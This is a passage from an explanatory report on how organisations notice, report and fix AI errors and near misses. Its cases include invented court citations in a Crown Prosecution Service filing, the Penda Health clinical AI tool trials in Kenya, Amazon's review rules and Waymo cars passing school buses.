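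The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers found damage to the shuttle's seals that the design was not supposed to allow. They analysed it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety and classified the damage as an acceptable risk. The shuttle flew again and returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted and raised the limit again. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the organisation's rules, and each step looked reasonable to them at the time. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the astronauts' lives.

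In the experiments, a person feels safer after escaping harm. The NASA case differs because a group turned its near misses into a technical standard, and newcomers inherited that standard without having seen the original doubts.

Something similar could happen when people check AI output. Suppose a lawyer uses AI to write 50 drafts a year, and one draft in 50 contains an invented source. The lawyer used to look up every source but now has time for only half. An invented source will get past the lawyer about once every two years, and even then nobody may notice. By that time, checking half the sources will have become normal. Van Steen and colleagues describe the general theory that pressure to save money and effort makes organisations drift towards the limits of safe operation without a clear view of the risk.

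Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much reliance the evidence justifies. They hypothesise that every satisfactory answer encourages people to rely on the system more, while severe failures may be too rare to correct this overreliance. They support the hypothesis with other people's research on overreliance, not new measurements.

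### Quick fixes and black holes

People can also recognise a near miss as a warning and still only correct it. *Learning from near misses*, a study of a large teaching hospital in Canada, interviewed 16 clinicians and 8 administrators about what happened after near misses. The interviewees described three kinds of response.

| Response | What happened | Why, according to the interviews |
|---|---|---|
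| Quick fix (the most common) | A clinician noticed the error and corrected it, and that was all | Harmless near misses happened all the time, and people were afraid to report them |
| "Going into a black hole" | Somebody reported the near miss and heard nothing back | Managers concentrated on daily operations and on events that had harmed patients |
| "Closing off the Swiss-cheese holes" | A report led the organisation to correct the problem | Managers saw that the event could have done serious harm and that they could prevent it |

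The last of these names refers to the psychologist James Reason's picture of an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

The study's 24 interviews, all at one hospital, show that these responses exist and how people explain them, but not how common each one is. Its main finding does fit the observations of nurses described earlier.

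A quick fix is often the right response. If a nurse had to file a report for every misplaced form, patients would wait longer for care. But the nurse sees only one event and cannot tell whether colleagues are fixing the same problem elsewhere. *Learning from near misses* therefore recommends that organisations decide which near misses need only a quick fix and which need action by the unit or the whole hospital.

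### When people feel safe enough to report

Psychological safety is the belief that colleagues and superiors will not punish or humiliate someone for speaking up. Gaskell's *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them* describes how Amy Edmondson, who also worked on the study of nurses, led a survey of 78 staff in a hospital's radiation oncology department. The researchers first asked staff how safe they felt at work. They then presented hypothetical near misses that came increasingly close to harming a patient, and asked staff how likely they were to report each one.

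Psychological safety made almost no difference to people's willingness to report events that merely could have happened, but the researchers found a "huge effect" for events that nearly happened. An AI system that puts a wrong dose in a treatment plan could produce either kind. If the first routine check catches the dose, staff can report it without much fear. If a technician notices it when the patient is already lying under the machine, several people have missed it, and the report could embarrass all of them.

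The survey measured what people in one department said they would do, not what they did, but records from NASA point in a similar direction. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) reports that Madsen and colleagues studied two decades of unmanned flights and found that people were less likely to report near misses when the organisation put less emphasis on safety. Reporting improved when leaders put safety ahead of other goals.

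Edmondson's team advises leaders to describe near misses as good catches, because people are less likely to report something that makes them look like failures. This advice is in tension with the experiments on risk, in which people who saw a near miss as a success became less careful. A manager could try to avoid the conflict by praising the person and criticising the process, for example by saying that the technician did well to spot the wrong dose, but that the patient nearly received it because three earlier checks failed. None of these studies tested that combination.

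### What AI adds

Most of this evidence comes from work without AI. AI adds some difficulties and makes others worse, but the evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Correcting an AI's output is an ordinary part of using it, so people have little reason to report the correction. This is a reasonable inference from the direct evidence, which comes from the nurses and the Canadian clinicians, because someone who asks a tool for a draft expects to edit it. An opinion article published by Apolitical, a website for public servants, notes that the finished document may not show that an error was corrected.

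The person who approves an AI's output often takes the blame for its mistakes. The case of the invented court citations below is direct evidence of this. It is less certain that the blame makes people report fewer AI errors, although the Canadian clinicians' fear of reporting suggests that it would. In cybersecurity, van Steen and colleagues cite an argument that victims can talk about near misses more openly than about successful attacks, because at least one defence worked. That may reassure a company, but it is less reassuring for an employee who approved something false before a colleague caught it.

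Updates to an AI system can make a lesson out of date. Frequent updates are well documented, as with the radiology devices mentioned earlier, but there is little direct evidence of how they affect what staff have learned. Suppose a team discovers that its AI system confuses two drugs with similar names and starts checking for that mistake. After an update, the system may stop confusing the drugs but start leaving out allergies, while the team keeps checking for the old error. A lesson about the work, such as comparing every prescription with the patient's record, is likely to last longer than a lesson about one version of a model.

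A vendor's software may hold the only record of what the AI produced, or it may keep no record at all. Draft One kept no drafts before it offered an option to store them. This is direct evidence from one product, and it does not show how often missing logs prevent organisations from learning.

When many people use an AI system, its errors can form a pattern that none of them sees. Suppose 40 employees each use the system for 500 documents a year, and it invents a source in one document in 2,000. The organisation has ten such errors a year, but each employee meets one only every four years on average. In a typical year, only about one of the 40 will see two, and everyone else who sees one can honestly call it a one-off. Even when an organisation collects signs of a problem, it can still miss them. There is direct evidence of this from the hospital staff whose comments about faulty alerts went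 unread for years, although those alerts followed written rules.

The person who caught an error may also be absent next time. Van Steen and colleagues describe the attempted theft of nearly a billion dollars from Bangladesh Bank in 2016, when a Deutsche Bank employee noticed that a payment instruction said "fandation" instead of "foundation". The employee's question led to the discovery of the fraud and prevented further losses of about $850 million to $870 million. Another employee might have let the payment through. Language models seldom make spelling mistakes, so people who check their work will probably get fewer clues of this kind.

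Van Steen and colleagues classify near misses by whether a person or a technical system prevented the harm, and whether they did it by acting or by not acting. The employee at Deutsche Bank prevented harm by acting. If an official never sends a letter containing an AI error because the case happens to close first, harm is also avoided, but no check caught the error. An organisation that records both as "no harm" will overestimate its defences.

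### Two court cases that did not exist

In June 2025 the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, was representing Romanian authorities who wanted two people extradited. One of its written submissions cited two earlier court decisions that do not exist, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*. The High Court's judgment in *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (2026) includes an unusually detailed account of what happened next.

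| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | The CPS's grounds of opposition cite the two invented cases |
| 12 June 2025 | A second document, prepared by a junior barrister, repeats them |
| 18 September 2025 | A judge reads the papers and allows the appeals to proceed, and nobody notices the error |
| 2 February 2026 | The CPS side's new written argument leaves the cases out without explaining why |
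| 3 February 2026 | Lawyers for the other side, who cannot find the cases, email the CPS |
| 10 February 2026 | The appeals are heard |
| 3 March 2026 | The CPS explains that the cases probably came from generative AI |
| 9 June 2026 | The CPS corrects its account of who caught the error |

People caught the false citations before the hearing, but eight months after they first appeared in a document. The judge found that they did not affect the argument or the judgment, so the case is a near miss as defined here. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, lists it as an incident and dates it from the first document. Calling it an incident is also defensible, because the other side's lawyers had to spend time searching for decisions that did not exist.

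The CPS learned mostly about the lawyer who reviewed the document. It accepted that AI was the likely source, but concluded that the critical failing was that the lawyer had not checked the document properly. Managers then examined 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer, found no similar problem and judged the work to be of a good standard. If those cases are typical, the lawyer is unlikely to have made this mistake in more than about 4% of cases. The check did not cover other lawyers who might use AI in the same way.

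Judging by the measures the High Court lists, the CPS learned less about the workflow. It reminded lawyers in its extradition unit of their duty to be accurate, reviewed its internal processes and shared the lessons more widely. None of these measures adds a specific check that a document must pass before filing. The article published by Apolitical describes the response as proportionate, but raises the question of whether the same workflow is still open to others doing similar work. This matters because, as the second document shows, a false citation in one submission could spread to the next without anyone using AI.

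The CPS at first wrongly concluded that its barristers' check had failed. In March it told the court that its barristers had not noticed the error until the other side raised it, and said it would take this up with them. In fact, the junior barrister had also been unable to find the cases and had told the CPS shortly before the other side did, so the check had worked, though late. The CPS's wrong account stood for three months and came to light only after the court had circulated a draft judgment that repeated it. A better question would have been why the CPS did not tell the court as soon as its own barrister warned it.

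The CPS concluded that the risk of a repeat was low. Its review of one lawyer's cases is reasonable evidence about that lawyer. But people found the errors by trying to look up a case. Some of them worked for the opposing side, and an organisation cannot count on its opponents to find its errors.

### Is it worth collecting more near misses?

One practical objection is that there would be far too many reports. If 500 employees each correct an AI system four times a day, and analysing each correction takes five minutes, the organisation would need about 21 full-time analysts. Adding more reports would also worsen the "black hole" problem in the Canadian hospital.

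Organisations usually respond by investigating only the events that pass a threshold. In American nuclear power, a "near miss" means an event that raises the risk of reactor core damage enough for the regulator to send an inspection team, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*. A hospital could similarly investigate every AI error that would have caused serious injury and let software count the rest. But if it set the threshold by obvious danger, it would repeat the airlines' mistake of ignoring near misses that look harmless. Reviewing a small random sample of minor corrections would reduce that risk with little extra work.

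More fundamentally, minor events may reveal little about major ones. Safety professionals have long relied on the common cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and serious accidents have the same causes, so preventing near misses also prevents accidents. To assess the evidence for this approach, Woodier (2023), in *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, reviewed 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other safety-critical industries, and conducted 52 interviews in healthcare, aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. He found no evidence that learning from near misses had made patients safer, and only limited evidence of improvements in the other industries. People often assumed the benefit because of the common cause hypothesis, which researchers have questioned and have not validated for different kinds of patient safety event.

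This seriously challenges the claim that more reports lead to fewer accidents. It does not prove that near misses are useless, since serious accidents are rare and a real improvement could be hard to detect. Woodier thinks near misses can help healthcare understand its systems and build better barriers. He also found that they seem to help in other industries as part of a wider safety management system.

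The plausibility of the common cause hypothesis depends on what an organisation counts as a near miss. It is much more plausible for an accident interrupted just before its last step, such as a wrong dose that a nurse stops at the bedside, than for a small error of another kind. If an AI system often misspells patients' names, correcting the spelling will probably do nothing to prevent a fatal dose.

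Managers who count reports may also be tempted to turn the count into a target. Staff can then keep quiet if departments are rewarded for having fewer near misses, or report trivial corrections if managers demand a minimum number. A low count should not reassure anyone, since reporting in the NASA study fell when the emphasis on safety was weak. A rise in reports after a hospital introduces AI could mean that the tool is making more errors or that staff have become more willing to mention them.

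An organisation can reduce this problem by using reports to find causes and measuring performance in another way, for example with planted errors. If managers still want a number to track, they could use the share of reports that received a reply explaining what had changed, or why nothing had. Staff cannot improve that figure by hiding near misses, and managers could use it to see whether reports are going unanswered.

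## Which changes to procedure have been tried, and did they help?

Once an organisation knows why something went wrong, it can change the model, the alert threshold, the interface, or people's roles, training or workload, or it can stop using the AI. Some of these changes are much cheaper than others, so managers may pick a cheap one that has little to do with the cause.

### Matching the change to the cause

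Suppose an AI tool gives a low score to a head scan that shows a bleed, and the radiologist sends the patient home. The table lists what an investigation might find and which change would fit each finding.

| Finding | Change that fits | Main risk of the change |
|---|---|---|
| The tool often misses thin bleeds | Model: retrain it on more scans of thin bleeds | The new version may do worse on other scans |
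| The score was just below the level that triggers an alert | Threshold: lower it | More false alarms |
| The screen showed "no bleed" although the tool was uncertain | Interface: display the uncertainty | Staff may stop noticing a warning they see all day |
| The radiologist and a colleague each thought the other was checking low-scoring scans | Roles: name the person who checks them | Nobody checks when that person is away |
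| The radiologist did not know that the tool misses thin bleeds | Training: show staff examples | People forget, and new staff miss the session |
| The radiologist had 90 seconds for each scan | Workload: add staff or give each person fewer scans | Higher costs or longer waits |
| The tool misses many bleeds, and nobody can fix it or reliably catch its errors | Stop using it, at least for this kind of scan | Staff lose its help where it worked |

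Several of these findings can be true at once. Investigators can test a proposed change by asking whether it would have prevented the event and how it would affect all the cases where nothing went wrong.

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed. At the current threshold, the tool flags 16 of them, along with 40 scans that show no bleed. At a lower threshold, it would flag 19 of them, along with 200 that show no bleed. The hospital would catch three more bleeds, but radiologists would have 160 more false alarms to check, which would take eight hours at three minutes each. If they do not have that time, they may start dismissing alerts, including the true ones.

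Training does not give more time to a radiologist who has 90 seconds for each scan. It also would not have fixed the broken digoxin alert described earlier, which needed a corrected rule. Training appeals to managers because they can often arrange it without the vendor's help or a larger budget.

Agreeing on responses in advance, as Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose, would also make it easier to restrict or withdraw a tool. If a new version of a model performed badly for one group of patients, for example, the hospital could return to the old version without anyone having to argue for an unpopular decision during a crisis.

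### A tool that clinicians had to ask for

The Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier belong to Penda Health, a private company with 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are not doctors but can diagnose and prescribe after three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda first changed its AI tool's interface, thresholds and timing, and then how managers supported the staff who used it.

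In February 2024 Penda added a button called AI Consult to its electronic patient records. When a clinician clicked it, the software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI language model, which returned comments on the case. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, combined usage records with interviews and discussions involving 42 staff. They found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months, but averaged 22% over the whole period.

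Some clinicians used the button only for difficult cases or to confirm a decision. A clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask for help, so Obong'o and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives to tools that help only on request.

Even when clinicians asked the tool for advice, they often left their plans unchanged. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians in Kenya review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had clicked the button for it. In 62% of the visits, the clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. In 362 visits, they continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the tool. In another 118, the advice led them to remove a risk, fully in 67 and partly in 51.

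The review also found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits (the 115 mentioned earlier). Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result.

The gap between 58% and 22% may exist because bad advice was often easier to follow, not because clinicians preferred it. When the researchers re-examined the cases that the panel had classed as major safety concerns, they found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the tool had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. A clinician can "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas beneficial advice usually requires a change of plan.

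Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. If 7.8% of the replies had been harmful by their standards, they would almost certainly have found at least one. The two groups may have judged harm differently, or looked at different kinds of request, since the physicians reviewed only the tool's longest type of reply. Either way, the clean internal audit was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed.

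The physicians did their review after Penda had decided to redesign the tool, so their findings cannot have prompted the redesign. Penda was trying to solve a different problem, which was that clinicians often did not ask for advice or did not act on it.

### Making the tool automatic

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, which Penda introduced in January 2025. The tool ran in the background of every visit and checked the notes whenever a clinician finished a section, such as the diagnosis. A green tick meant it had found no problem, and a yellow bell marked a moderate concern, which the clinician could choose to read. A red alert marked a serious concern, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing but could still reject the advice.

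Penda needed many attempts to get the design right. In early tests, the tool checked the notes only when the patient was about to leave for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. The first design also showed nothing when the notes were fine, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming, a problem Penda solved by adding the green tick.

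Red alerts appeared too often when part of a patient's history was missing, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. Penda's staff learned only by watching clinicians at work that the tool replied too slowly to be useful when many people used it at once. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average wait to less than three seconds.

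To test whether the new version helped, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the others, the tool ran without showing its alerts, so Penda could see which ones they would have received. The study covered 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025.

To see whether clinicians were acting on the alerts, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At the start it was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had made little difference. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so it concluded that it needed to change how clinicians used the tool. If the alerts had been poor, persuading clinicians to follow them would have made care worse.

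### Coaching people to use it

From March, respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached the other clinicians every week. Managers told each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how this compared with their peers, which surprised many clinicians. Managers also publicly recognised the people and clinics that used the tool well.

The coaching also revealed that some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicine, so even good advice could arrive too late. Coaches asked them to write the notes while the patient was still there, which was a major change for some.

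The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed at about 40% among the others. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before it intervened. The share of their visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, but did not fall in the other group. But the clinicians who ignored the most alerts slipped back towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suggest they may have lost interest.

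For the study's main measure, Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians check a random sample of 5,666 visits for errors. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how many fewer errors they found in visits with clinicians who had the tool than in the other visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
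| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

After coaching began, there was about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In the first month, the reductions in both kinds of error were small enough to be due to chance.

The coaching probably helped, but the study cannot show how much. Penda was also making the tool faster and more reliable during the first month, and clinicians were getting used to it. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the clinicians who had the tool.

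The physicians rated the clinicians' notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes). The physicians still found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where the tool's last rating of the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

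During the first month, according to a patient safety report, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not always appear at that stage and the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

Measuring people by their unresolved alerts rewards them for agreeing with the AI, because a clinician who correctly rejects a bad alert gets the same mark as one who ignores a good alert. Penda could reduce this incentive by regularly reviewing a sample of rejected alerts and crediting clinicians for the ones they were right to reject.

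### Why fewer errors did not lead to better outcomes

A randomised trial of the new version began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and 103 clinical officers worked with or without the automatic version of AI Consult. Researchers called the patients after 3 and 14 days. They counted a treatment as a failure if, for example, the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

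Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI tool (102 of 4,693) and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians did not (94 of 4,654), a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others.

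As in the earlier study, physicians gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans written by clinicians who had the tool. Outcomes were not measurably better, and there are several possible reasons why.

Probably most importantly, treatment rarely failed in either group. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. A patient prescribed the wrong medicine for a cold, for example, will usually recover anyway.

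A rough calculation shows how hard it is to detect an improvement in these conditions. Without the tool, a group of 4,700 patients would have about 94 treatment failures. If treatment errors caused all of them, and the tool prevented 13% of those errors, as in the 2025 study, there would be about 12 fewer failures. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in more than a third of such trials. The true gap would be smaller, because some failures have causes that no clinician can control.

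The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. They estimate the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which are even rarer, could require more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians may also have underused the tool. The trial added no incentives or enforcement to make them follow the tool's advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28% of cases.

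The comparison group was also demanding. Penda already audited its clinicians' work and gave them feedback, so there was less room for improvement than at a typical clinic. Clinicians in both groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss cases with each other. Some clinicians without the tool had probably also learned from the earlier version, which Penda had offered since 2024.

Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever when they had the tool and 79% when they did not, which is not a significant difference. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool. The language model cost about 4 cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system.

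### Adding a human approval

Penda added an AI check to people's work, but other organisations respond to errors by adding a human check to work done with AI. Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures within a week in March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). During one of them, customers could not check out or see prices for six hours.

The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, was planning to require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats this report along with Amazon's denial that it requires any such approval.

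Amazon also disputes that AI was the main cause. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company says it has addressed the problem and updated its staff guidance.

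Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about the failures. The first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, and the second left this out. Treadwell also wrote that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day programme in which engineers had to get two reviews for each change to 335 critical systems. None of these accounts includes figures on whether the measures reduced failures.

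If Amazon's explanation is right, requiring a senior engineer's approval would be a poor remedy, because a senior engineer who did not know that the wiki was out of date could have approved the same mistake. It would make more sense to remove outdated pages, have the tool show the age of its sources, and limit how much of the site a single change can affect. A general review would be easier to justify if AI-assisted changes were causing many different kinds of failure, as the first version of the document suggested.

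Green, whose research on human oversight of government algorithms appears earlier, objects more broadly that a rule creates a false sense of security when people cannot do the checking it requires. He says such a rule lets an organisation keep using a faulty system and shifts the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the error. By this reasoning, a company could make a senior engineer responsible for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

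Green's evidence comes mostly from people who judge predictions, such as a judge who reads a risk score and cannot test whether it is right. A software engineer can run and test code before release, and can often reverse it afterwards, so Green's criticism still applies to code review, but less strongly. Approvers still need enough time, as well as information that the first engineer did not have. A software company could get the evidence of effective oversight that Green asks for by planting faults in some changes and counting how many the approvers find.

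### The time it takes to review

AI can also increase the amount of work that needs approval. In Rogelberg's article, the cybersecurity consultant Lukasz Olejnik warns that AI assistants can help engineers produce more code faster but may disrupt how companies write, check and release it.

Careful review also takes concentration. Roytburg cites an analysis by the company ActivTrak of 164,000 workers, in which time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools. Other changes at work may have contributed.

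Suppose eight junior engineers each make five changes a week, and two senior engineers split the reviews equally, spending half an hour on each change. Each senior engineer then reviews for 10 hours a week. If AI doubles the number of changes, each needs 20 hours. If each still has only 10, they must either halve the time they spend on each change or let a queue build up. A junior engineer whose work is waiting in the queue has a reason to ask for a quick approval.

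A company can avoid much of this by requiring approval only where a mistake could do serious harm. If one in ten of the 80 weekly changes affects a critical system, the two senior engineers each need only two hours a week to review those changes properly. Amazon's reported focus on 335 critical systems would fit this approach. But someone has to recognise which changes are risky, and a change that looks harmless may affect a critical system unexpectedly.

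### Deciding who is responsible

Adding a second checker can make the first one less careful, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A junior engineer may expect the senior engineer to find any mistakes, while the senior assumes the junior has already tested the code.

A company could specify exactly what each person has to check. Instead of asking a senior engineer to "review" a change, a rule could state that the author must run the tests and that the approver must check which other systems the change could affect. The approver would still need time to check the work and the authority to reject it. A hospital could likewise specify who checks the scans that an AI tool has marked as normal.

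### Whether anyone carries out the changes

Even a well-chosen change helps only if the organisation makes it. Pope and Sillito (2026) examined what happened to changes engineers proposed after failures at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Wikimedia publishes its incident reports, task lists and code reviews, so the researchers could follow proposals from the report to the finished code. The study was not about AI, but any organisation that investigates AI errors has to go through the same steps.

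The researchers collected 477 incident reports from 2015 to 2024, which contained 1,362 proposed actions. About 8% of the reports proposed none. For comparison, they took random samples of 500 tasks and 500 code reviews from Wikimedia's other work.

Engineers completed most of the proposed changes that Pope and Sillito could track. Of 1,703 code reviews connected to incidents, engineers had abandoned only 128, and 28 were still open when the researchers collected the data. The researchers suggest that engineers may have chosen carefully which changes to propose.

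But 411 of the proposed actions, or 30%, had no link to any task or code review. Some may have been finished without a link being added, and others may never have been started. An organisation that counted only the linked actions could overestimate how many of its lessons led to a change.

The changes were also slow. Engineers gave them high priority, yet the median change took more than twice as long as other work, partly because engineers often had to investigate further before they knew what to change. Many of the changes were to server configurations, where a mistake could cause another failure, so some of the delay may have been worthwhile, even though the original weakness remained in the meantime.

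Wikimedia may do better than most organisations, because anyone can look up its unfinished tasks. Earlier research reviewed by Pope and Sillito found that planned changes often fail because people lack time, nobody is responsible for the change, or it does not seem urgent. Organisations also tend to favour quick actions over ones that address more complicated causes. A hospital might therefore send out a reminder about an AI tool within a day, while a proposal to give radiologists more time for each scan waits for funding.

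Giving every proposed change an owner, a deadline and a link to the resulting work would make such delays visible. If the change will take months, the organisation also needs a temporary measure, such as restricting the tool to cases where staff have time to check its output. The owner of the change should also be responsible for ending the temporary measure, or staff may still be following it long after the problem has gone.

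## How can an organisation know that a fix has worked?

An organisation can make a change on time and still have the problem that prompted it. In November 2025 Waymo, the self-driving taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, updated its software because its cars had been driving past school buses as children got on or off. Some of its cars in Austin, Texas, kept doing so after the update. The school district had cameras on its buses, so it could check Waymo's assurances against its own footage.

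### Violations before and after the update

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) is extended. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A contractor filters the footage, and the district's police decide whether to send the car's owner a citation (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The cameras recorded 19 violations by Waymo's cars between 19 August 2025, the first day of school, and 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*).

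Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The software has features that keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how it predicts what other road users will do, and as a result it sometimes wrongly classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way and made it drive on. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

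Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all from 25 September or later. Its explanation therefore doesn't cover at least seven of the district's 19 violations. The district's first violation came in the opening week of school, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, before most cars had the faulty release. Waymo added other improvements around school buses to the same update but did not explain the remaining violations in its report.

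On 5 November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that software updates were in place. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers replied on 20 November that the cars had committed five more violations since that letter. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district's police chief said in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined.

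The five violations show that the assurance was premature, but they are weak evidence that the update didn't work. All five happened by 14 November, and Waymo did not finish installing the update until 17 November, so some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. To settle this, an investigator would need to know which version each car was running.

Later violations are harder to explain in this way. Waymo had received a 20th citation by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Its cars committed further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but the cars already had the update and the recall changed nothing in them, so the violations after it do not show that a second repair failed.

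Waymo said its performance had improved materially, and violations fell from 19 in the 13 weeks before 17 November to 5 in the next eight weeks. But schools close for part of the winter. If they were closed for two of those eight weeks and the risk per school week had not changed, a drop at least this large would happen by chance nearly one time in five.

Two federal agencies are still investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations, opened its inquiry in January 2026 and later added an event from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can demand a recall, opened a formal query in November 2026 into whether the update was adequate for 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said most of the incidents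 it had identified happened after Waymo reported the update complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the query is not a finding that the update failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total count confidential. If the incidents are genuine violations, the update did not end the problem. But they do not show whether the rate rose or fell, because the period after the update lasted nearly a year and nobody outside Waymo knows how many school buses the cars met during that time.

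### A wrong answer from a remote worker

The violation on 12 January had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives the sequence:

1. At about 7:55 in the morning, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, a five-lane road, to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out.
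2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus. It was the first vehicle to do so.
3. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
4. The car's software sent a question to a remote assistance worker, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
5. Another vehicle passed the bus.
6. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
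7. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The November update could not have prevented this. It corrected software that made a waiting car drive off to get out of the way, but this time the car drove off after a person gave a wrong answer.

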